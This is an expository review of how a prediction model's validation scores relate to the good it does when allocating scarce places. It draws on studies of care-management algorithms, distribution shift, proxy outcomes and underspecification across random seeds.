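# Validation performance and real-world utility when prediction models allocate scarce resources

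## How a prediction score becomes an allocation

A prediction model uses what an organisation knows about a person to estimate something it does not yet know, such as whether a patient will be seriously ill next year. Hospitals, employment offices and aid programmes use these estimates to decide who gets help when there is not enough for everyone who needs it. Before a model goes into use, its developers normally test it on records they held back while building it, and the result is the model's *validation performance*. The organisation, however, cares about *deployment utility*, the good that the allocation does in practice. Two models with the same validation performance can do different amounts of good or select different people.

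### A hospital programme with too few places

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex health needs attention from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems need a way to choose whom to enrol. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used commercial algorithm for making that choice, using the records of nearly 50,000 patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

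The algorithm's inputs, or *features*, came from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year. They were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. From these the algorithm computed a single number for each patient, the *score*. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received background information and had to consider whether the patient would benefit. Patients in the programme made up 1.3% of the sample.

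A programme's *capacity* is the number of people, k, or the share of the population, α, that it can reach. The simplest way to fill it is the *top-k rule*, which gives the k places to the k people with the highest scores. The hospital's procedure was more complicated, but much of the research studies this simple rule. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates it on a public, partly synthetic version of the same hospital's data. The paper counts a patient as *qualified*, meaning someone the programme is for, if the patient would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the coming year. When the minimum was one illness, 55% of patients qualified, compared with 32% for two and 19% for three.

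The utility of an allocation was the share of selected patients who were qualified, also known as *precision at k*. If 320 of 1,000 patients are qualified and there are 250 places, giving every place to a qualified patient yields a precision of 1 but leaves 70 qualified patients without a place. The measure is also crude because, when patients need at least two illnesses to qualify, it counts a patient with two the same as a patient with seven.

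### The problem in formal terms

Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation*, write the task in a more general form. Each person has features x and an outcome w, which nobody knows when the decision falls due. A policy π maps the features to 1 (give this person the resource) or 0 (do not). A utility function u gives the value of either decision for a person whose outcome turns out to be w. The planner's problem is to

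maximise E[u(w, π(x))] over all policies π, subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α,

where E stands for the average over the population. In words, do as much good as possible on average while treating at most a share α of the people.

Ranking people by their expected outcome is the best policy when the gain from treating someone with outcome w, u(w, 1) − u(w, 0), increases linearly with w. The planner can then sort people by the expected value of w given their features and work down the list until the places run out or another place would do no good. The hospital simulation meets this condition. There, w is 1 for a qualified patient and 0 for anyone else, and every qualified patient who gets a place adds the same amount of utility, so the expected gain from selecting a patient is proportional to that patient's probability of being qualified. The planner doesn't know the true probabilities and has to use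 a model's score p(x), based on past records, in their place, so the allocation can be no better than the order in which the score ranks people.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested how well a prediction model could allocate places, using a 2% sample of German labour market records. Suppose an employment office wants to reach the 15% of jobseekers who will be out of work longest, but has places for only 10% of all jobseekers. For every 1,000 jobseekers, a random draw would give 15 of the 100 places to people in the target group, and perfect foresight would give them all 100. The model, trained on these records, gave them 42.

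The letter w can also stand for either what will happen to a person without the resource (the *baseline risk*) or the difference that the resource would make (the *treatment effect*). The care programmes are meant to make a difference, but according to Obermeyer and colleagues, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so their developers can predict needs instead of treatment effects.

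### What the validation score measures

Developers usually split their records into three parts. They fit models on the *training data*, compare them on the *validation data*, and keep the *test data* for a final check. Jain and colleagues put 60% of their patients in the training data and 20% in each of the other two parts. They compared models on the validation data and drew the 1,000 candidates for each simulated allocation from the test data.

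Since all three parts came from one hospital's dataset, even the test data can show only how well a model performs on more patients of the same kind. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of test internal validation. External validation uses people from another place, period or setting. The paper's example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients who entered the study between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women from 2015 to 2019.

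Many training procedures minimise *log loss* (or cross-entropy), and Jain and colleagues used it to compare their models. If a person turns out to be qualified, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the model's predicted probability that the person is qualified; if not, it is −ln(1 − p). For a qualified person, the penalty is 0.11 if the prediction was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Log loss is the average penalty over everybody, and a model does well on it only if its probabilities are about right.

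*Accuracy* is the share of people whom a model places on the correct side of a threshold, often 0.5. A model can have high accuracy even if it cannot rank people. For example, if 19% of patients are qualified, a model that gives every patient a score of 0.1 is 81% accurate at a threshold of 0.5.

The *AUC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of all possible pairs of one qualified and one unqualified person in which the qualified person has the higher score. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all the probabilities from the ovarian tumour model by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. A surgeon relying on that threshold would be badly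 misled, but a programme with a fixed number of places would still select the same people, because they would still have the highest scores.

This makes AUC look like a better guide to an allocation than log loss. A model whose predictions are all close to 0.5 has a high log loss and can still, as Jain and colleagues note, rank people very usefully. But AUC has a weakness too, which depends on how the scores are used. *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications* (Shmueli, 2019) distinguishes three uses. A spam filter acts on each message separately, emergency staff rank patients by urgency but eventually see them all, and a hiring committee interviews only the ten best candidates. AUC suits the emergency patients, because their whole order matters. The hiring committee doesn't need the order of the candidates below the cut-off, yet mistakes there lower the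 AUC just as mistakes near the top do.

### Ten people and two models

A small example shows how much this can matter. Ten people apply for help, four of them qualified (Q) and six not (N). Two models rank them from highest score to lowest:

- Model A: Q Q N N N Q Q N N N
- Model B: N Q Q N Q Q N N N N

There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a Q and an N. In A's ranking the first two Qs each stand above all six Ns and the other two each stand above three, which makes 6 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 18 pairs in the right order. In B's ranking the count is 5 + 5 + 4 + 4, which is also 18. Both models have an AUC of 18/24, or 0.75. The number of qualified people who get a place under the top-k rule is another matter:

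| Places (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With two places, A reaches two qualified people and B reaches one. With five, A still reaches two, but B reaches three. An office with two places should therefore use A and an office with five should use B, but the AUC doesn't help either office choose.

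Accuracy and log loss can also fail to separate the models. If each model labels its top four people as qualified, each classifies six of the ten people correctly. Log loss depends on the probabilities themselves, but suppose both models assign the same ten probabilities, equally spaced on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)). Then the order affects log loss only through the sum of the qualified people's ranks. That sum is 16 for both models (1 + 2 + 6 + 7 and 2 + 3 + 5 + 6), so their log losses are equal.

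One can also compare each model's allocation with the best possible one. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, use the term *decision loss* for the utility a planner gives up by allocating on predictions instead of true outcomes. With two places, the decision loss is zero for A and one qualified person for B. With five places, enough for all four qualified people, it is two for A and one for B.

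### Four sources of the gap

In this example, validation performance differs from deployment utility only because of the metric. The ten people are the ones who will get the places, "qualified" means what the office intends, and nobody overrides the ranking. In practice, the two can also differ because the population changes, because the model predicts the wrong outcome, or because of what staff do with the score.

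*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on, including changes in the population. Such differences are common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that many public bodies lack the data or staff to build their own models and have to use public ones or buy from vendors, whose performance figures usually describe some other population or task.

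Under *covariate shift*, the mix of people changes, but people with the same features still have the same outcomes on average. In winter, for example, more of an emergency department's patients have respiratory illnesses, but a patient with given symptoms and test results is as likely to need intensive treatment as in July. The allocation can get worse even if the model's estimate for each patient is as good as before, because whether a patient gets a place under the top-k rule depends on who else came in that day. Ren and colleagues make this dependence central to their account. Patients with the same illness tend to arrive together, and the staff decide about all of them at once.

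Under *conditional shift*, outcomes change for people with the same features. Suppose a new drug keeps many heart failure patients out of hospital. Their diagnoses and past claims look just like those of earlier patients, so a model trained on older records will rank them too high, and they will take places from patients who are now worse off. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) also lists changes in clinical practice, measurement technology and documentation as causes.

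*Selective labels* arise when an outcome is recorded only for people whom an earlier decision selected. For example, doctors can confirm certain blockages of the heart's arteries only by catheterisation, an invasive test that they order for few patients. Schubert and colleagues took three models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) and trained them further on patients at one American hospital who had had the test. The models predicted who would need a stent or a bypass within ten days, with AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients. Untested patients had no such label, so the researchers compared their scores with serious cardiac events in the following 30 days. The AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance (0.5) and means that patients with higher scores tended to be less likely to have such an event.

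The likely reason is that doctors test patients with a harmless-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood result, and such patients are often ill. A harmless-looking ECG can therefore go together with disease in the tested group, even though it is mostly a sign of low risk among the untested. The two AUC ranges also refer to different outcomes, and a cardiac event is an imperfect sign of a missed blockage. That cannot explain all of the difference, because models trained at a Chinese hospital on the kinds of heart attack that show more clearly on an ECG reached AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients and the same events. Validation at a second hospital would not have exposed the problem if its records also covered only tested patients.

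The allocation also depends on which outcome the model predicts. The care programme was for patients with complex health needs, but its algorithm predicted the cost of their care in the following year. It did that well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost the health system about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, which a check against held-out cost data would not have revealed. At the 97th percentile, Obermeyer and colleagues counted 4.8 chronic conditions per Black patient and 3.8 per White patient.

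A *proxy* is an outcome that stands in for the one that matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding a feature to a model can improve its predictions of the proxy and worsen its predictions of the true outcome. In the paper's main example, the proxy is arrest and the true outcome is crime. People in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour, so adding neighbourhood to a model improves its predictions of arrest. If neighbourhood has little to do with behaviour itself, adding it also worsens the model's predictions of crime.

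A score affects an allocation only if somebody acts on it. In the care programme, doctors made most of the decisions. The patients who enrolled had 3.3% of the active chronic conditions in the sample. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated giving the same number of places to the patients with the highest predicted costs, who had 4.7%, and to those with the most predicted chronic conditions, who had 7.6%. The top-k rule in a simulation can therefore select a quite different group from the one that gets the places. The doctors did not necessarily choose badly, because some high scorers were ineligible, for instance because they lived in a nursing home, and a doctor may know which patients would make use of a nurse's help. In a large pilot study cited by Liu and colleagues, randomly selected caseworkers got a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but they largely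 ignored it.

Researchers disagree about which of these sources deserves the most attention. Some expect a model that does better on held-out data to do better in use, and think the gap needs only a modest correction. Those who study *underspecification*, the fact that one training procedure could return many models with equal validation performance, worry most about the population, because these models may behave differently when the people change. Others focus on the metric. Shmueli prefers lift, which compares the top of a ranking with a random draw of the same size, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which weighs correctly flagged people against false alarms. Researchers who want to predict treatment effects think the main problem is the choice of outcome, which even a perfect forecast of illness would not fix. Liu and colleagues want evaluations to follow the whole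 path from prediction through staff decisions to results. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues ask whether the money for a better model would do more good if spent on more places.

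## The case for trusting validation performance

If a planner knows how much each type of person would benefit from a scarce resource and only needs to predict who belongs to which type, better predictions should lead to a better allocation. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) made this argument in *Prediction Policy Problems* to economists, who they thought were neglecting such decisions.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

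A policymaker who considers paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dances cause rain. Somebody deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs only the chance of rain, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues call decisions like the one about the umbrella *prediction policy problems*. If X₀ is the decision and Y the outcome, the effect of the decision on the payoff is

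d(payoff)/dX₀ = ∂(payoff)/∂X₀ + ∂(payoff)/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀.

Calculating the first term requires a prediction, because the value of an umbrella depends on how much it rains. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it requires a causal study. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so this factor is zero and the decision requires only a prediction.

The argument applies only if the decision-maker knows the payoff function and the decision doesn't affect the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Under these conditions, a model needs only low prediction error. Its coefficients don't have to describe causes, and developers can choose between versions of the model by comparing their validation performance.

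Their main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Of 98,090 patients who had one in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. The researchers trained a model on two thirds of these patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and ranked the remaining third by predicted risk. In that same period, 24.2% of the riskiest 10% died, as did 43.5% of the riskiest 1% (the figure in the paper's table; the text has 56%). The researchers then simulated giving the riskiest 10%'s operations to eligible patients who had not had one, starting from those at median risk. Across all of Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations and free $158 million a year for people who would benefit.

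The result depends heavily on the conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself may have caused some of them. They also checked whether the riskiest patients might have the most to gain, and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk. The simulated policy would postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have survived the year, almost four for every futile operation avoided. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the harm of delaying those operations compares with the benefit of avoiding futile ones, which a prediction model cannot determine.

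### From prediction error to lost utility

A short calculation gives a limit on how much utility prediction errors can cost. Let p be a person's true expected outcome given their features, and q the model's estimate of it. As in the hospital simulation, let each qualified person who gets a place add one unit of utility. The policy π_p gives places to the share α of people with the highest p, and π_q to the share α with the highest q. Ranking on q instead of p then loses

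L = E[(π_p − π_q) p] = E[(π_p − π_q)(p − q)] + E[(π_p − π_q) q].

The last term cannot be positive, because no policy with the same capacity selects people with a higher total q than π_q does. The loss is therefore at most the sum of |p − q| over the people on whom the two policies disagree, divided by the size of the whole population.

Suppose two people want the last place. Their true chances of being qualified are 0.50 and 0.40, but the model estimates them at 0.42 and 0.45, so the place goes to the second person, whose true chance is 0.10 lower. The model's two errors, 0.08 and 0.05, add up to 0.13. If they had added up to less than 0.10, the model would have ranked the two people correctly.

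The policies can disagree about at most a share 2α of the population: α whom only π_p selects and α whom only π_q selects. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it follows that

L ≤ √(2α) × √E[(p − q)²],

where the second factor is the model's root-mean-square error. With places for 10% of people and an error of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.045, or about 45 qualified people per 1,000, against 100 places.

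A loss that large is possible. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 100 have a 60% chance of being qualified, another 100 have a 15% chance, and the rest have none. A model predicts 37% for the first group, 38% for the second, and correctly predicts zero for everyone else. Its root-mean-square error is only about 0.1, but if 100 places go to the people with the highest predictions, they all go to the second group, and about 15 qualified people get a place instead of 60.

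The bound is loosest when there are few places, because the error is averaged over everyone and the largest errors may all concern the few people near the top. With an error of 0.1, the bound exceeds the number of places once capacity falls below 2%. The hospital's care programme enrolled 1.3% of patients, or 13 per 1,000, but the bound allows a loss of 16 per 1,000.

A planner cannot measure p − q directly, because held-out records show what happened to each person, not how likely it was. But the mean squared error on those records equals E[(p − q)²] plus a variance that no model with the same features could remove. This variance is the same for every such model, so the model with the lower squared error in validation also has the tighter limit on lost utility. Similarly, if a model's log loss is d above the lowest attainable value, the lost utility is at most √(αd). Two models that both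 come close to the lowest attainable log loss therefore cannot differ much in utility. This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that models with similar scores had nearly equal utilities.

### Good allocations from coarse estimates

The formula describes the worst case for where the errors fall. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) shows that a planner can usually do well with much less accuracy. In the paper's setting, the planner has enough money to treat K of M groups, such as schools or age brackets. Each group has an average treatment effect between 0 and 1, and the value of an allocation is the sum of the effects in the treated groups. The planner estimates the effects from a trial and treats the K groups with the highest estimates.

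Casacuberta and Hardt prove that, for most natural distributions of effects, about M/ε observations are enough to find an allocation with at least 1 − ε times the best possible value. Estimating every effect to within ε takes more, on the order of M/ε² observations. That accuracy also guarantees a good allocation, because the loss is at most 2Kε when no estimate is off by more than ε (the counterpart of the bound above). For ε = 0.01, the difference is between about 100 observations per group and 10,000, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

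The proof uses the cut-off, the smallest effect among the groups treated in the best allocation. If every estimate is within ρ of the truth, a group whose effect is more than 2ρ above the cut-off always gets the treatment, and a group more than 2ρ below it never does. Mistakes can happen only between these limits, where swapping one group for another loses at most 4ρ. If the effects are not bunched together, the number of groups between the limits also shrinks in proportion to ρ, so the total loss shrinks with ρ². Errors of order √ε therefore keep the loss to ε. The number of observations needed grows with 1/ρ², so the planner needs M/ε observations instead of M/ε².

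The same reasoning works for individuals ranked by risk. Suppose their true probabilities lie evenly between 0 and 1, there are places for 10% of them, and no estimate is off by more than 0.02. The two policies can disagree only about people within 0.04 of the cut-off, who make up 8% of the population, so the loss is at most 0.08 × 0.02, or 1.6 per 1,000. Halving the largest error halves both factors and reduces the limit to 0.4 per 1,000. So once a model is fairly accurate, improving its validation performance can add little utility.

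The theorem fails if many groups have effects close to the cut-off but not at it. In the paper's example, half the groups have an effect of ½ − 2ε and the other half ½ + 2ε, and estimates accurate only to √ε are too imprecise to distinguish them. Even then, choosing groups at random would lose only about 4ε of the best value.

Casacuberta and Hardt tested their method on data from five randomised trials, each with usable data on between 233 and 3,712 people. The treatments were small school classes in Tennessee, one-off grants to very poor households in India, job training for disadvantaged workers, acupuncture for chronic headaches and a licorice gargle to prevent sore throats after surgery. The researchers divided the participants into groups in several ways, treated each group's measured effect as its true effect, and drew simulated observations from it. With about M/ε observations, the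 allocation missed its target for fewer than 5% of the possible budgets on average, and treating one extra group always made up the shortfall.

This was an easier test than a real trial would be. A group could have as few as three treated and three untreated members, so many of the measured effects would have differed by chance alone. The researchers then rescaled the effects to lie between 0 and 1. Both choices probably made good and bad groups easier to distinguish than they are in practice.

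### When the population changes

Everything so far assumes that the people in the validation data resemble those who will compete for places. Covariate shift changes the mix of people but leaves each person's p unchanged. If no group's share of the population grows by more than a factor of C, the mean squared error grows by at most a factor of C, and the bound on lost utility by at most √C. For example, if respiratory patients make up 10% of an emergency department's cases in summer and 40% in winter, and the mix within that group stays the same, C is 4 and a maximum loss of 45 per 1,000 doubles to about 89. If the winter patients include a group that was absent from the validation data, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

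The bound also fails under conditional shift, because p changes. If the new heart failure drug lowers patients' risk from 0.5 to 0.2, a model that was perfect in validation will still rank them above kidney patients whose risk is 0.4, which loses 0.2 for every place that goes to a heart failure patient instead of a kidney patient.

But in practice, models have often kept their ranking under shift much better than these limits require. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, most of them image classifiers, and tested each on held-out images from the training source and on images from a different source. Accuracy often fell on the new images, but models with better validation accuracy usually still did better on them. After a rescaling that stretches both ends of the accuracy scale, the models' two accuracies lay close to a straight line.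 For satellite pictures, with training data from 2002 to 2013 and new data from 2016 to 2018, the line accounted for 98% of the variation among 162 models. For wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, it accounted for 88% among models first trained on another image collection and 54% among models trained from scratch.

These results favour choosing the model that does best in validation, although they concern accuracy in image recognition, not precision at k. Later research has found exceptions. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the new images, the correlation between validation accuracy and new accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for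 images on which the correlation was negative, and it found a set of 55,000 with a correlation of −0.60. Models with better validation accuracy therefore tended to do worse on more than three quarters of the new images, but their gains on the rest hid this in the average. They did worse for patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, among others. A hospital allocating places mainly among such patients could choose the wrong model if it relied on the overall score.

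Because the algorithm searched for a reversal, the result shows only that such a set exists. Random sets of images kept the positive correlation. However, Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlations on models that the algorithm had not used, so the finding is not just a product of the search. The size of the sets it could find also varied a great deal. For models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then tested on recognising objects in sketches, the largest set with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images.

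The X-ray models may have relied on *spurious correlations*, links that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, gives the example of an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays that happens to correlate with a disease. A model that relies on the marking could miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, identify the shifts that would expose this kind of reliance and show that the straight line disappears under them. They infer that most of the leading test datasets do not contain such shifts, because those datasets still produce the line. A defender of validation performance could reply that many of the datasets record real changes of place and time, so harmful shifts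 may be uncommon. Counting datasets cannot settle this, because nobody chose them to represent the changes that hospitals and welfare offices face.

Errors in the training data can also reverse the ranking of models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrong labels, together with features irrelevant to the outcome, can be enough to make accuracy after a shift fall as validation accuracy rises. Insurance claims and welfare records probably contain both. Such failures are also hard to foresee. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data and finds that these methods failed where strong spurious correlations separated the subgroups.

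Miller and colleagues had themselves found an exception in medicine. They trained models to detect tumours in images of breast cancer tissue, then tested them on images from a new hospital with different staining and imaging methods. Models with 95% accuracy in validation ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. The differences remained when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Training on altered copies of the images reduced the differences but did not remove them. This is an example of underspecification, because a hospital could not have used validation accuracy to tell which of these models would work on its own images.

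## The case that equal scores can hide different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022; preprint 2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that developers in many fields face the same problem as the hospital choosing among the breast cancer models. They trace the problem to underspecification in the *pipeline*, meaning everything developers do to train and validate a model.

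### Why a tie in validation may not be a tie in use

When two models have the same validation score and developers choose by that score alone, their choice depends on something arbitrary, such as which model they trained last. If one model would do more good in use, the organisation gets it only by luck. More validation data from the same population would only confirm the tie.

Models can agree on thousands of held-out cases and still work differently. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs that show birds in nature and cars in cities. A model can recognise a bird by its shape or by the trees behind it, and the difference matters only when a photograph shows a bird in a city. Averages also hide mistakes in small groups. If rural patients make up 1% of the held-out records, a model can misclassify an extra 30% of them and lose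 only 0.3 percentage points of overall accuracy. A slight gain among everyone else would cancel that loss.

Teney and colleagues measure how underspecified a task is by considering all the models that developers could get from a given type of network. They look for the largest set of these models that fit the training and validation data well but disagree with one another on nearly every case from a new population. The larger this set's share of all the models, the more underspecified the task. They conclude that developers cannot use validation performance to identify the best model for a new population unless they add assumptions, more varied data or expert knowledge.

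Underspecification means that equal validation accuracy does not guarantee equal accuracy on new data. This is compatible with the straight lines in *Accuracy on the Line*, which compare models with different validation accuracies. Models with the same validation accuracy can still differ on new data, and those differences appear as scatter around the line. The scatter was small for the satellite pictures and large for the tissue images.

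Models whose log loss is close to the lowest attainable (the *Rashomon set*) can lose only a limited amount of utility. The argument is also compatible with this limit, because the limit loosens when the population changes.

### When every model fails

D'Amour and colleagues call other failures structural, because the model that is best for the training population is the wrong one for deployment. Suppose the irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays is a better sign of disease there than anything else in the image. The best-scoring model will use the marking, as will every model that scores nearly as well, and all of them will do badly at a hospital without it.

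Now suppose the lungs show the disease as clearly as the marking does. Some training runs will produce a model that uses the marking, and others a model that uses the lungs. Their validation scores will be equal, but only the models that use the marking will fail elsewhere. This is underspecification. It is easier to fix than a structural failure, because developers can switch to a model that ignores the marking without losing any validation performance, while fixing a structural failure means accepting a lower score. The ECG models that did worse than chance among untested patients were probably a structural failure, because the link that caused their errors was real among the tested patients.

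Variation between identically trained models is therefore the sign of underspecification, while a uniform drop suggests a structural problem. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) has examples of both. It tests four models that detect attacks on industrial computer networks, using F1, a score that combines precision with the share of attacks detected. A decision tree scored 0.97 on held-out data but 0.18 on a different network, with a standard deviation of 0.01 over five training runs. Two other models fell just as consistently, to about 0.25. The fourth averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so it did badly on average and its result also depended on the run.

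### Changing only the seed

Training a neural network involves chance. The software starts from random weights, reads the records in a random order and often switches off random parts of the network along the way. A number called the *seed* determines these choices. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same pipeline several times with different seeds, confirmed that the resulting models had nearly the same held-out scores, and then ran *stress tests*, which check behaviour that the overall score doesn't capture. Nobody picks a seed for its effect on patients, so if it has one, the pipeline has left that behaviour to chance. The tests were of three kinds:

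- A *stratified* test scores a model separately for different groups in the held-out data, such as patients with lighter and darker skin.
- A *shifted* test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs from another type of camera.
- A *contrastive* test changes something about a case that should not matter, such as the time of a blood test, and checks whether the prediction changes.

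The researchers also trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs from four types of camera, then tested them on photographs from a fifth. The networks did almost equally well on held-out photographs from the first four types, but their AUCs varied more on the fifth. Two networks that differed only in their random seed gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar types, but the reliability of their probabilities differed clearly for the fifth.

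A test of networks that classify skin conditions gave a similar result. Overall accuracy hardly varied between runs, but accuracy within some skin types varied more. Scores for small groups are noisy, so chance may explain part of this variation.

The health-record study compared 15 models that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The models used three types of network, each trained with five seeds. For the contrastive test, the researchers moved patients' blood tests to another time of day and removed all results outside a standard panel. The timing and choice of tests depend largely on a hospital's routine, but altering them changed some of the models' decisions, and the number of changes varied with the seed.

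### From predictions to places

These studies measured predictions, not allocations. Errors that don't change how patients are ranked don't affect who gets a place. But if a clinic ranks patients from several cameras together and a network's probabilities are too high only for the fifth camera, patients from that camera will move up the ranking and take places from others.

A simple example shows how much utility a tie in validation can hide. An office has 100 places. In validation, 75 go to urban applicants and 25 to rural ones, and in deployment it is the other way round. Of the people selected with model A, about 90% of the urban ones are qualified but only 50% of the rural ones. With model B, the figure is 80% for both groups. The expected numbers of qualified people who get a place are:

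| | Urban | Rural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, model A | 67.5 | 12.5 | 80 |
| Validation, model B | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Deployment, model A | 22.5 | 37.5 | 60 |
| Deployment, model B | 20 | 60 | 80 |

If a share r of the places goes to rural applicants, A reaches 90 − 40r qualified people and B always reaches 80. The two are equal only when r is 0.25, the share in validation. In an entirely urban district, A would do better, reaching 90 people. The example assumes that each group's number of places and each model's precision within a group are fixed. Under the top-k rule, both could change with the mix of applicants because the cut-off would move.

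Suppose the office's pipeline returns A with half of all seeds and B with the other half. Ten training runs could then all reach 80 people in validation, but in deployment the five that produced A would reach 60 while the five that produced B would still reach 80. If the pipeline returned A every time, all ten would fall to 60 and the failure would look structural, even though a model like B exists and scores just as well in validation. Changing the seed can therefore reveal underspecification but cannot rule it out.

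Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, extended the seed experiment to lists of patients. Using Stanford's health records, they trained ten networks, differing only in their seed, to predict who would have an emergency hospital admission within 30 days, so that a care manager could contact the patients at highest risk. The AUC was stable at about 0.91, but the networks ranked different patients highest, and shorter lists overlapped less. For a list of 30 patients, the gender balance varied by 10 percentage points between runs, or about three patients. Averaging the outputs of ten networks halved that range.

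The order was least stable where there were few positive cases. For admissions due to diabetes, the training and validation data held only 701 positive cases among five million predictions, and two networks disagreed about the order of roughly one pair of patients in five. With logistic regression, a simpler method, the disagreement was about one pair in twenty. All these patients came from the same hospital as the training data, so the lists differed without any distribution shift. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues did not measure how much good each list would have done, and different lists can have nearly equal utility, which is known as *allocation multiplicity*.

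### What later experiments add

The clearest recent confirmation comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model on 460 hours of recordings, using six random seeds. The word error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points between seeds on held-out recordings from the training source, but by 8.57 points on recordings from another source. The seed that scored best on the held-out recordings did worst on those from the other source. On a third dataset, the error rate for Black speakers, which was the highest of any group, varied by 4.68 points between seeds.

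In the same study, the effect depended on the training data. With 460 hours of speech, the seed mattered more than the degree of audio compression for 23 of 30 combinations of speaker group and fairness measure. When Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed mattered more for only six. Repeating the 460 hours three times did not reduce the variation.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained models 100 times and tracked the risk estimates for individual patients. In simulated data with 500 training records, a neural network's estimate for a medium-risk patient varied over a range of 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network's size, when only the random seed changed. The range was 39 to 49 points when new training records were drawn each time. Miller and Blume call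 the two effects comparable, but by these figures the effect of the seed was only about a quarter as large. Logistic regression fitted with a standard method didn't depend on the seed and was at least as accurate as the neural network.

In real data on heart attack patients, the networks' estimates varied most for those at high risk. This variation rarely affected treatment decisions, because the treatment threshold was a 7% risk of death and these patients were well above it. A programme with few places would have its cut-off among these high-risk patients, so the same variation could change who gets in.

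Models built with different methods can also have the same score but classify patients differently. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared models for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, on the records of 6,087 patients. Logistic regression and a neural network both had an AUC of 0.84. At a threshold of 2% risk, logistic regression flagged 98% of the patients with a clot and correctly cleared 31% of the others, while the network flagged 82% and cleared 75%. The gap would probably be smaller with a fixed number of places, because both models would have to select the same number of people.

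Researchers who compare models need to allow for this variation too. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulates it for medical imaging and finds that it raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

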